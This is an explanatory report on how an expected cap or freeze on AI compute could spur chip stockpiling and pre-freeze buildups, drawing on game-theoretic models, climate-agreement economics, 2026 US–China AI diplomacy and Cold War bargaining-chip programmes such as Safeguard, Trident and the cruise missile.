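# Buildup before a freeze: bargaining chips, stockpiling and the race that an AI cap might start

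## What is a buildup before a freeze, and which limits on AI are being discussed?

A pre-freeze buildup is the extra building, buying or testing that a party does because it expects a limit. For example, a company that expects a ban on the chips it imports may order a year's supply at once instead of buying month by month. Chinese technology firms did something similar in early 2025, when they rushed to order Nvidia's H20 processor shortly before the US government restricted its sale to China.

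The pattern is familiar from arms control, where governments have hurried to test weapons before a test ban took effect. It matters for AI because a growing number of people want to limit how fast companies develop it. Laws and treaties take months or years to negotiate, so everyone they will bind knows about them in advance.

### The terms

Most plans for slowing AI involve compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Compute comes mainly from chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H20 and H200 or Huawei's Ascend series. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments could check compliance with compute limits because the chips are expensive and specialised, and the most advanced models need thousands of them.

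A cap is an upper limit that the parties agree on or a government imposes. It might apply to the number of chips a country holds, the size of a single training run, or the compute a company uses for research. A freeze is a cap set at whatever the parties hold or do on a given date. A pause is a temporary halt to an activity, such as training models more capable than today's, and need not stop a company from buying chips.

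An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. On 1 March two governments announce that, from the following 1 January, neither country may hold more AI chips than it holds on 31 December. The reference date is 31 December, when inspectors count the chips. The number they find in each country is its baseline, the quantity that determines its limit. The announcement window runs from when people first expect the limit until it takes effect. Here it lasts ten months, or longer if word got out before March.

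Suppose a country has 1 million chips in March and 1.5 million at the end of December. Its baseline is 1.5 million, and it may keep the extra half million for as long as the freeze lasts. Not all of that half million is a pre-freeze buildup, because the country would have bought some of those chips anyway. Nobody can observe how many it would have bought if no freeze had been expected, which makes the buildup hard to measure in a market that was already growing fast.

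### Three reasons to build early

Countries can buy the same chips for quite different reasons. In the invented case, the country buys them to raise its baseline. Chips it holds on the reference date count towards its allowance for years, so it gains by holding more on that day whether or not it needs them. It will want whatever the inspectors count, and if they ignore quality, old and cheap chips serve as well as the newest. Purchases will probably bunch before the reference date and fall afterwards, and some of the hardware may sit in warehouses for lack of electricity or buildings. The country also has reason to disclose its holdings fully, or to exaggerate them, because chips that the inspectors don't know about may not count.

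A government may instead want a bargaining chip, which is a programme it funds or keeps alive at least partly to trade away in negotiations. The programme need not be finished or even very useful to its owner, but the other side must know about it and be willing to give something up to end it. Officials will tend to defend its budget by pointing to the talks, and its funding will depend more on how the talks are going than on any date in a draft agreement. The best evidence of the owner's motive comes late, when it receives a good offer. If it keeps the programme anyway, it probably wanted the programme for its own sake.

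The Chinese firms that ordered H20 chips were stockpiling, which means buying more than they needed at the time so that they could keep going after the supply stopped. Their orders fit neither of the descriptions above. American export controls restrict what Chinese firms can buy but don't cap what they may own, so nobody was going to measure a baseline, and private companies don't usually order chips to offer them in a negotiation. A stockpiler concentrates on things it cannot make or replace. In AI that includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor, without which the chip is of little use. A stockpiler uses up its stock after the cut-off, and it prefers to keep quiet because publicity may lead the other government to impose the ban sooner.

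Stockpiling is useful only if the limit is on the supply of chips. If a later agreement capped the number of chips a country could run, a stockpile would be worth very little to anyone who meant to comply.

One shipment can serve several of these purposes, and outsiders rarely learn why people approved it. It helps to ask what would have made them stop. Moving the reference date into the past removes the reason to pad a baseline, but a firm that fears running out would still have reason to stockpile. A guaranteed supply would reassure that firm without removing the incentive to pad a baseline.

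### Where limits on AI stand in December 2026

No cap on compute binds the United States and China. The limits in force are one-sided, with the American government restricting which AI chips Chinese buyers can get. It tightened those restrictions on 16 November 2026, and the new measures cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese customers had ordered few of them.

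Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The May meeting covered guardrails for AI, but the two sides signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Days before the September summit, officials held the first US–China dialogue on AI as part of a round of trade consultations, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On the day of the talks, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026).

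The Washington summit produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next session due by November, and a channel through which the two governments can contact each other about AI incidents. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the announcement by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), kept to "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote almost immediately that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*,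 quotes him as also rejecting any "globalist scheme of control".

In Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders went slightly further in what they said. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", and that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposed strong regulation of AI and would not let it happen, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on keeping AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

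The most definite result was an agreement between the leaders, according to Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026) opens *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* with the fact that neither side has explained how this would work in practice. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs the main unfinished business. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

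The two governments have a forum and a contact channel, but they have announced no number, baseline or reference date for anything to do with AI. Proposals for these come from researchers, company heads and a few legislators.

### What the proposals would limit

In the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow AI, but they proposed no limit and left open when and by how much to slow it.

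Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Amodei wants legislation that would require leading developers to assess risks, admit outside testers and host evaluators inside their companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would restrict how a company uses a finished model but would not cap its chips. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they govern.

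In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability and systems that show listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

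The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published the most detailed set of possible domestic limits. It released them a week after the employees' letter and called them tentative. *How to pace the US frontier* begins with a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce the pause would be to make companies spend all their compute on inference, that is, on running existing models for outside customers. The group sees this as a stopgap, though one the government could order now with very little preparation.

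A milder version sets minimum shares. Companies would have to devote, for example, 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the group would instead have auditors make sure that companies published the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that sneaked capabilities work into the safety share would then pay for research that its competitors could read. The safety minimum might start at 5% and rise once the arrangement seemed to work. Because the shares are fractions of a company's compute, a company with twice the compute could do twice the research, and nobody would need to measure a baseline.

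Instead of the compute shares, the government could let companies use a model for AI research only once some months, perhaps nine, had passed since it finished training. In the group's modelling, this would allow faster progress than the shares while models were weaker and slower progress once they were stronger, when the group thinks delay is most valuable. The rule resembles Amodei's wait, but with a longer delay and a cut-off date that moves forward with the calendar.

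The AI Futures Project would most like a cap on risk itself, if governments could run it competently. Independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would hold it below some level, for example 1% a month. The group admits that this is enormously high. The American aviation regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. But the group argues that even 1% might be very hard to achieve while AI is improving very quickly.

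*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between countries, describes how action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Readers discussing the announcement took the plan to rely mainly on suppressing new algorithms while the world's stock of compute keeps growing. One of them preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms improve at whatever pace was still possible, and guessed that this alone might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. If these readers are right about Plan A, its limit would not restrict a rush for chips, but the limit on compute would.

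The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit both. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which the group describes as near the frontier in 2025, each took four to five times as much computation as the ceiling would allow. Governments would find existing AI chips, consolidate them in monitored facilities and track new ones as factories made them. They would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The halt could last decades.

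The treaty's drafters want it to bind everyone because they doubt that one country could achieve much alone. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose reaching it in stages. If governments did this, developers would know roughly what the final limits would be well before those limits applied to them.

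## When does an expected cap make it rational to build more now?

A party that expects a limit has to guess what an extra chip will be worth once the limit binds. Economists have studied versions of this problem for decades, mostly for weapons and pollution, and their models do not all give the same answer.

### Two rivals and a possible freeze

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals each hold 100 units of computing equipment and a freeze at current holdings may be coming. Adding x units beforehand costs x²/20, because buying in a hurry gets steadily more expensive. Ten units cost 5 and thirty cost 45. Once a side has added x units, the next one costs about x/10. Both sides care only about being ahead, and a lead of one unit is worth 1 a year. The rival closes the gap after a year if there is no freeze, but under a freeze the lead lasts five years.

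When neither side expects a freeze, an extra unit is worth 1, so each side keeps adding until the next unit costs 1, which happens at 10 units. Each finishes at 110, having spent 5.

Now suppose both sides put the chance of a freeze at 50%. An extra unit is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3, so each side adds 30 and finishes on 130. The ratio between them is the same as if neither had expected a freeze. But a freeze now allows 260 units in total instead of 220, and each side has spent 45 instead of 5.

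Neither side can avoid this by holding back alone. The table gives one side's expected result, which is the value of any lead (negative if it is behind) minus what it spent.

| | Rival adds 10 | Rival adds 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 | −5 | −65 |
| Adds 30 | 15 | −45 |

For instance, a side that adds 30 units while its rival adds 10 gets 15, because its lead of 20 units is worth 3 each and it spent 45. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each side does better by adding 30 whatever its rival does, but both would do better if they each added 10 than if they each added 30.

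If the chance of a freeze is p, an extra unit is worth 1 + 4p and each side adds 10 + 40p units. A 10% chance therefore raises each side's addition from 10 to 14, and a 90% chance raises it to 46. The length of the freeze matters as much as its likelihood. At even odds, each side would add 55 units if both expected the freeze to last ten years, but the same 10 as with no freeze if they expected it to last one year. This is awkward for treaty drafters, because making a freeze firmer and more durable improves the treaty but also gives both sides more reason to build before it starts.

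The ratio stays equal only if both sides can build. Suppose one side can get no more than 12 units, which is roughly how American export controls are meant to limit Chinese buyers. If nobody expected a freeze, this limit wouldn't matter, because each side would want only 10. With a freeze at even odds, the unrestricted side still adds 30 and the restricted side adds all 12 it can get, so the freeze locks in 130 to 112. The unrestricted side comes out 9 ahead after its costs, and the restricted side loses about 61. The restricted side therefore has good reason to refuse a freeze with a future reference date, or to insist on an earlier date.

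The incentive reverses if each side has to give up whatever it adds after the announcement. An extra unit is then worth 1 without a freeze and nothing with one, which averages 0.5 at even odds. Each side adds 5 units, half of what it would have added if nobody had mentioned a freeze. But if both sides think there is more than a 20% chance that the negotiators will relent and let everyone keep what they have, an extra unit is worth more than 1 again and the rush resumes.

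### Arming to get a better deal

Nobody negotiates in this example, and the freeze sets each side's limit at what it already holds. Real limits come out of talks, where extra capacity can help a side even if inspectors never count it, because it changes the threat point, which is what each side would get if the talks failed.

Suppose a deal is worth 100 to two sides together and each would get 30 without it. If they split the gain from agreeing equally, each gets its 30 plus half of the remaining 40, for a total of 50. One side then spends 5 on weapons that would raise its own fallback to 40 and cut its rival's to 20. The same rule now gives it 60 and the rival 40, so it has gained 10 by spending 5, without using the weapons. If the rival buys the same weapons, the shares go back to 50 each and each side has wasted 5.

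How much the two sides build up before a deal depends on how they expect to divide things. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two sides that contest a piece of land. Each has a fixed amount of labour to split between guns and farming. They choose their guns first, with no way to limit them by contract. Then they either divide the land or fight, and the better-armed side is more likely to win all of it. Dividing is better for both because each extra piece of land adds less output, so half the land for certain beats an even chance of all of it. Both sides still arm, even though they never need to fight, because guns determine what each could expect from a fight.

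The two sides divide the land by a rule that both know in advance. Under split-the-surplus, both gain the same amount over what they would get from fighting. Under equal sacrifice, both give up the same amount from their ideal outcome, which is the most a side could take while leaving its rival just willing to settle. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives weight to both the ideal outcome and the threat point, which is what each side would get from fighting.

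When the sides start out equal, each gets half the land under every rule, so the guns make no difference to the final division. Yet split-the-surplus leads to the most guns and equal sacrifice to the fewest, with Kalai–Smorodinsky in between. Under split-the-surplus, a gun directly raises its owner's claim, while both sides share the loss from having less to divide. Under equal sacrifice, a gun lowers its owner's ideal outcome and helps only indirectly, by lowering the rival's. Both sides are better off under the rule that gives the threat point the least influence. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that diplomats' pious statements against threats may do some practical good, because a norm against rewarding threats makes guns less useful.

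This ranking may not carry over fully to a cap, because it depends on the land having diminishing returns. If the sides were dividing money, worth the same to both however they split it, all three rules would give the same shares and the same arming. Very unequal sides may also disagree about which rule is best, though in the economists' numerical trials this happened only when the gap was substantial. Even so, a freeze at current holdings looks like a bad case, since each side's allowance rises one for one with what it builds. Under a cap at the same fixed number for both sides, building more would not raise a side's allowance.

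Rivals that trade have more to lose from a breakdown. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, model two countries that contest a resource and would trade with each other if they settled peacefully, but not if they fought. The ranking of the rules is the same as without trade, except that equal sacrifice leads to no arming at all if the gains from trade are large enough. Each country would then rather share the resource and trade than own all of it without trade, so its ideal outcome no longer depends on who would win a war. Split-the-surplus can also lead to no arming over part of that range, but arming is possible there too.

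In their model, the effect of expecting a deal also depends on what the parties would otherwise do. Two equal countries that expect to fight each put half of their resource into guns. If they instead expect to settle by splitting the surplus, the same formulas give a smaller share, about 41% for moderate gains from trade. Expecting a deal therefore reduces arming if both sides would otherwise have armed for war, but it can raise arming if they would otherwise have had no quarrel to settle. Garfinkel and Syropoulos add that their result covers a single round. If the countries must bargain again later, war may become attractive, because the winner could eliminate its rival and no longer need to arm.

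### Waiting for a climate agreement

Climate negotiations raise the same problem. The Kyoto and Copenhagen meetings left binding limits on emissions to later talks. Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, modelled what governments do while they wait. Two regions set their own policies in the first period and negotiate their emissions in the second, with payments between them if necessary. A region that is lax now, for example by building coal plants, makes its later emissions cuts more expensive. After the talks, each region gets what it would have had without a deal, plus a share of the gain from agreeing that is set by its bargaining power.

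Waiting makes both regions laxer, in up to three ways. Beccherle and Tirole call one of them brinkmanship. A region with many coal plants would pollute heavily if the talks failed, so its neighbour will concede more to avoid failure. A region with strong bargaining power gains most from brinkmanship because it captures most of what the neighbour gives up, and the gain is also larger when the neighbour suffers badly from pollution.

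Effort substitution works through the region's own fallback. Without a deal the region would keep polluting heavily, so early cleanup would be worth less to it. A region with little bargaining power gets most of its payoff from this fallback, so it avoids the effort of cleaning up now. The remaining effect, raising a rival's cost, arises when each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the last. If one region has committed itself to polluting heavily, the other's own pollution does it more harm, so it cuts back even without an agreement.

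The result is more pollution, even after the agreement, than if the regions had signed at the start. But to tell whether an expected limit causes a buildup, one has to compare regions that expect talks with regions that expect none. Beccherle and Tirole find that expecting talks can either raise or lower pollution.

The reason is that expecting talks has two opposing effects, which can be found by subtracting the condition for a region that expects no talks from the condition for one that does. Being lax lets a region threaten its neighbour with more harm, which helps it in bargaining. But a deal would stop the region from polluting as much as its coal plants allow, which removes some of the ordinary benefit of being lax. The region becomes laxer only if the bargaining gain is larger than the lost benefit. When damage rises in proportion to pollution, bargaining power affects the size of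 the difference between the two but not which is larger. In one simple case, where the regions invest in green equipment, the two are equal, and each region invests as much as it would if no talks were coming.

The answer is clearer for pollution permits. Suppose a region can sell permits now that companies may use after the talks. In the model, with damage again proportional to pollution, regions sell these permits only if talks are coming later, and not if they negotiate at once or never expect to negotiate. A region with strong bargaining power sells them to make failure worse for its neighbour. A region with no bargaining power sells them because buyers expect a deal to make permits scarce, and so pay the high price that will hold after it. The sale reduces what the region would have if talks failed by only the lower price that would hold without a deal. Beccherle and Tirole advise countries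 that cannot agree on an ambitious treaty to at least agree to limit the issue of such permits.

The permit case looks more like padding a baseline than the green-equipment case does, because a permit is cheap to create and is an entitlement that stays valid after the agreement. Chips are expensive, but under a freeze at current holdings they would carry the same sort of entitlement.

### Why expected talks can also reduce investment

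Some investments weaken the investor's bargaining position. *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (Harstad, 2016) models countries that pollute and also invest in green technology, and finds that they invest less when they expect negotiations. A country that has built wind farms can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others can insist that it take on most of the cuts, while a country that has invested nothing can argue for a larger allowance. Economists call this a hold-up problem: one party pays for an investment and others gain part of the return through bargaining. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) illustrates this with a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders who wanted concessions complained that countries like Denmark started with an advantage because they already used more renewable energy.

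Countries in this model invest too little even when no talks are coming, because clean energy in one country lets the others pollute more. Expected talks reduce investment further, because each extra wind farm matters less if the countries are going to cut emissions together anyway. The loss can be large enough to leave every country worse off than it would have been with no agreement, particularly if there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting. Once the investment decisions have been made, every country still gains from negotiating, so none will refuse to talk.

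The timing of the limit can reverse this. If the countries agree on emission caps before they invest, each has to meet its energy needs within a known allowance, and a tight cap makes wind farms more valuable. *Climate Contracts* (Harstad, 2012) shows that investment falls again as the agreement nears its expiry, because new talks are coming. One remedy is a strict set of caps that stays in force unless the countries agree to replace it. A country that hasn't invested would find those caps painful and would be desperate to renegotiate, so a well-prepared country would have the stronger bargaining position. An article from the University of Oslo compares this with trade agreements, which don't expire but which governments renegotiate from time to time.

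This result conflicts less than it seems to with the rush in the worked example, because in both, countries arrive at the talks less ready to accept a limit than they could have been. They keep or add to the things that would make a limit harder to meet, and neglect what would help them adapt to it. For AI, this suggests that an expected cap could speed up chip purchases while discouraging work on training models with fewer chips. A developer that had shown it could manage with little compute might have to accept a small allowance.

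Bargaining isn't necessary for an expected limit to change behaviour now. Açıkgöz and Benchekroun (2016), in *Anticipated International Environmental Agreements*, left it out and assumed that countries know the form of a future limit in advance. Pollution builds up over time, so what a country emits today matters tomorrow. Whether it emits more or less before the limit depends on how the limit is defined:

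- A fixed emission level, set at exactly what countries would have emitted anyway, lowers emissions now. Countries normally have some reason to pollute early, since a dirtier world forces the others to cut back later, and a fixed level removes that reason.
- Tightening the fixed level raises emissions now, because a cleaner future makes today's pollution less harmful. If the level is tight enough, emissions may end up higher than with no agreement.
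- A limit defined as a constant cut from business as usual raises current emissions if the cut is small and lowers them if it is large enough.

So even the direction of the response can change with the size of the cut. Knowing only that a limit is coming is not enough to predict whether there will be a rush.

### The conditions for a rush

Taken together, the example and the models suggest when a party gains by building early.

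- More capacity has to bring a larger allowance or a better deal. Chips do this under a freeze at current holdings, and coal plants do it in climate talks. Wind farms have the opposite effect.
- The parties must measure holdings, or settle the limit, after the building has taken place. A cap at a number that nobody can change afterwards gives no credit for late purchases.
- The owner must be able to keep and use what it built, or at least trade it for something. Otherwise the limit destroys the ordinary value of the equipment, and the bargaining value has to make up for that.
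- A lead has to last longer under the limit than it would without one. In the worked example the whole rush comes from the difference between five years and one.
- The party must be able to get the extra capacity in time. If a shorter window doubled the cost of every purchase in the example, each side would add 15 units at even odds instead of 30.

These conditions concern what the builder gains for itself. They leave out whether it wants the agreement and whether its building could prevent the agreement.

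### When the buildup changes the odds of an agreement

In the worked example, the chance of a freeze was 50% whatever the two sides did. Suppose instead that each unit both sides add beyond 10 lowers that chance by half a percentage point, because the buildup makes them trust each other less. A less likely freeze gives each side less reason to build early, so each adds about 27 units instead of 30, and the chance of a freeze ends up at about 42%. The buildup could also make a freeze more likely, perhaps because it frightens both governments, and that would give each side more reason to build early. If each unit beyond 10 raises the chance by half a point, each side adds 35 units and the chance of a freeze rises to about 63%.

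Neither case is very reassuring, because both sides still want only a lasting lead from the freeze. If each also values the freeze for its own sake, rushing has a further downside. Suppose the freeze is worth 200 to each side, and each unit added by either side lowers the chance of a freeze by a quarter of a percentage point (the same half-point when both add one). Each unit then lowers its owner's expected value by another 0.5, and each side adds 22 or 23 units. A government that thinks AI is very dangerous and that an agreement is fragile would value the freeze much more, and might not rush at all. This would not restrain a government that regards the freeze mainly as a way to preserve its lead.

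Talks can also make war more likely by weakening a deterrent to arming. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models two sides that arm in secret before they dispute a prize. War starts when a strong side, unsure how strong its opponent is, decides to risk fighting. Talks reduce this uncertainty, so war becomes less likely at any given level of arms. But fear of a destructive war helps deter both sides from arming. When they expect talks, they are more likely to arm, and the overall chance of war ends up higher than without talks. This result holds when arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

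A mediator can avoid the problem without the power to enforce a settlement. In the version Meirowitz and colleagues study, the mediator hears from each side in private, then proposes terms. Sometimes the mediator keeps a strong side from learning that its opponent is weak, so the strong side accepts less than it would otherwise have demanded. This minimizes what a weak side gains by pretending to be strong, and also what it gains by becoming strong. Their result depends on secrecy, and they leave open whether inspections, which would make arms easier to see, would increase or reduce arming.

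A rush to build could most directly spoil an AI agreement by leaving more compute in place when a pause begins. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries could sustain a pause in AI development if either might secretly break it. That depends on how much time a country has to respond after its rival starts to cheat. In Gan's illustrative example, which borrows several figures from the AI Futures Project, the follower starts six months behind and gets about four fifths of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, those ideas run out as the follower closes in, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

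Compute, however, keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that cheats later has more chips and needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. After 24 months, the follower's catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to less than six. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs only while catching up takes at least 6.89 months, which is true for about the first 19 months.

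On these figures, a rush that doubled both sides' compute before the pause began would have the same effect as six months of growth and cut the 19 months to about 13. A rush by the follower alone could do more damage. If the follower had as much compute as the leader while still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, too short for the agreement to work at the monitoring cost Gan assumes. Halving that cost would extend the original 19 months to nearly 32.

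## Did weapons funded as bargaining chips win concessions in the Cold War?

During the Cold War, American officials often got money for weapons by presenting them as bargaining chips. They traded some of these weapons, kept others long after the bargaining ended, and gave up one bomber without getting anything in return.

The early cases come from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear weapons. The first round opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and ended in May 1972 with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles and had no end date, while a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers. The second round, SALT II, began in November 1972 and aimed at lasting limits on missiles and bombers. President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader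 Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the outline at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have up to 2,400 missiles and bombers, and up to 1,320 of the missiles could carry MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target). The two countries did not finish the treaty until June 1979, and the US Senate never approved it.

### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

In March 1969, President Richard Nixon announced Safeguard, a planned network of nuclear-armed interceptors for shooting down incoming warheads. The first two of its twelve sites would guard silos of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force. Later sites would protect the rest of the country against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

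Soon after the announcement, Nixon told the scientist Jerome Wiesner, who opposed the system, that he needed it "as a bargaining chip with the Russians". Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, doubts that this was the whole story. Nixon kept pushing for nationwide defence, the part Congress liked least, which would have been an odd way to protect a bargaining chip. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, also told him in May 1969 that a complete ban on missile defences was probably not in the American interest. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary who lobbied Congress for Safeguard, thought missile defence was both worth having and good to bargain with.

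Congress nearly ended Safeguard in its first year. On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over an amendment to deny it funds, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the vote that saved it. When Congress debated the funding again in 1970, the administration openly argued that it needed something to trade. Some members replied that funding research would be enough to strengthen the negotiators' position. Others, who prevailed, thought the United States would have nothing to offer in return for Soviet limits unless it committed to deploying the system. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, points out that Soviet leaders probably knew how narrow the support was and may have given the system less weight as a result.

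Officials privately thought less of Safeguard than they told Congress. One Army analysis estimated that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out Soviet attack. Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned in April 1970 that the system would meet its technical specifications but do very little for the military.

That same month, American negotiators proposed limiting each side to a single site around its capital. The Soviet Union already had one around Moscow and accepted promptly. The United States had no site around Washington, and the Senate refused to fund one. In August the Americans added a proposal for a total ban. In March 1971 they proposed that each side keep what it was building, which meant four American sites and one Soviet site. Soviet negotiators rejected this as unfair. The 1972 treaty allowed each side two sites, one at its capital and one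 at a missile field. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one, the number the Soviet Union had accepted in April 1970.

The United States did gain a concession in May 1971, when Soviet negotiators, who had wanted a treaty on missile defences alone, agreed to discuss limits on offensive missiles at the same time. They would have had little reason to agree unless they wanted to stop the American defences. Soviet interest in limiting defences was also fairly new. In 1967 Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, had tried and failed to persuade Premier Alexei Kosygin that both sides should restrict them.

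Both facts suggest that Safeguard had some value in the talks. But Soviet leaders may have had their own doubts about the cost and feasibility of missile defence, and Woolf thinks they might have sought limits even if Safeguard had never gone ahead.

Few of the people responsible for Safeguard were strongly attached to it, which made it easier to trade. The Army's missile defence agency preferred a different design, and Bell Laboratories wanted no more contracts of this kind. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, thought the fights in Congress had made Nixon more willing to trade it away.

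Nixon had traded away most of Safeguard, and its one remaining site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in September 1975. The House of Representatives voted within days to shut it down, Congress cancelled it, and it closed in February 1976. Safeguard had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 prices. American missile defence then became a research programme again (Baucom, 1989, *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative*).

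### Trident and the cruise missile

The Pentagon asked for its next bargaining chips within a month of the SALT I signing. In June 1972 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, proposed speeding up Trident, a new submarine-launched missile. He also proposed developing a long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low enough to evade radar. Laird wanted to show Moscow that the United States would match its buildup. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, worried that Soviet air defences might become able to stop ballistic warheads. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, judges that neither man had a convincing case for the cruise missile.

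The United States originally pursued a naval cruise missile partly for bargaining. Soviet negotiators had apparently refused to discuss their own naval cruise missiles early in SALT I, and American officials concluded that they would keep refusing until the United States had something similar.

Elliot Richardson, Laird's successor, wondered whether Trident and the planned B-1 bomber gave him enough leverage. "Can we propose another program?" he asked the military chiefs, according to *SALT II*, an official U.S. Department of Defense history. The Soviets did want to stop Trident. In October 1973 they proposed banning new types of submarine missile, and in July 1974 Brezhnev asked for a halt to both Trident and the B-1.

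These were poor offers. Under the 1974 proposal, the Soviet Union would also have kept its lead in the number of missiles, and American aircraft based in Europe would have counted against the American total. But the Pentagon probably wouldn't have traded Trident even on better terms. It had opposed a freeze on MIRVs in 1973 because that would have threatened Trident. That September two of Kissinger's aides, Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, warned him that American leverage came from real programmes such as Trident, the B-1 and the cruise missile, and that officials had not faced the need to limit some of them. Neither the Vladivostok outline nor the final treaty stopped Trident, which the United States began deploying in 1979 and kept.

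James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in July 1973, thought his colleagues were looking for leverage in the wrong place. In January 1974 he told them it would come from convincing the Soviet Union that the United States would otherwise start a major new buildup. Kissinger replied that this would work only if the Soviets believed it. Schlesinger's threat cost nothing to make and required no one to give up a weapon, but it depended on Congress funding the buildup, which Kissinger doubted it would do.

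The cruise missile seems to have had little effect on the Soviet side at first. Huisken tentatively suggests that until about mid-1974 Soviet officials took it for a bargaining chip and refused to react. In May 1974 a Soviet military newspaper warned that American plans for the weapon were "by no means just talk", and by early 1975 Soviet concern was obvious. In August 1975 Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, told Kissinger that Moscow could not accept a treaty that left the Americans "11,000 free warheads" on cruise missiles. He said the leadership had hoped to propose cuts in military spending but would now have to ask for more money for air defence and a Soviet cruise missile.

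American officials had estimated that defending against the missile would cost the Soviet Union $6–7 billion a year for ten years. Huisken thinks the estimate was probably too high, because the Soviet Union was already improving its air defences to meet the B-1. Still, Dobrynin's complaint is fairly direct evidence that the missile worried Soviet leaders.

By then the Americans wanted to keep the cruise missile. In December 1974 a Pentagon review considered merging the Air Force and Navy versions. It kept both, mainly because they had to fit different launchers, but also because two visible programmes would be useful in the talks. Schlesinger soon saw a large role for a conventionally armed missile, and by 1975 several European allies wanted a ground-launched version that could reach Soviet territory. Huisken notes that this growing enthusiasm made it harder for American negotiators to accept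 limits.

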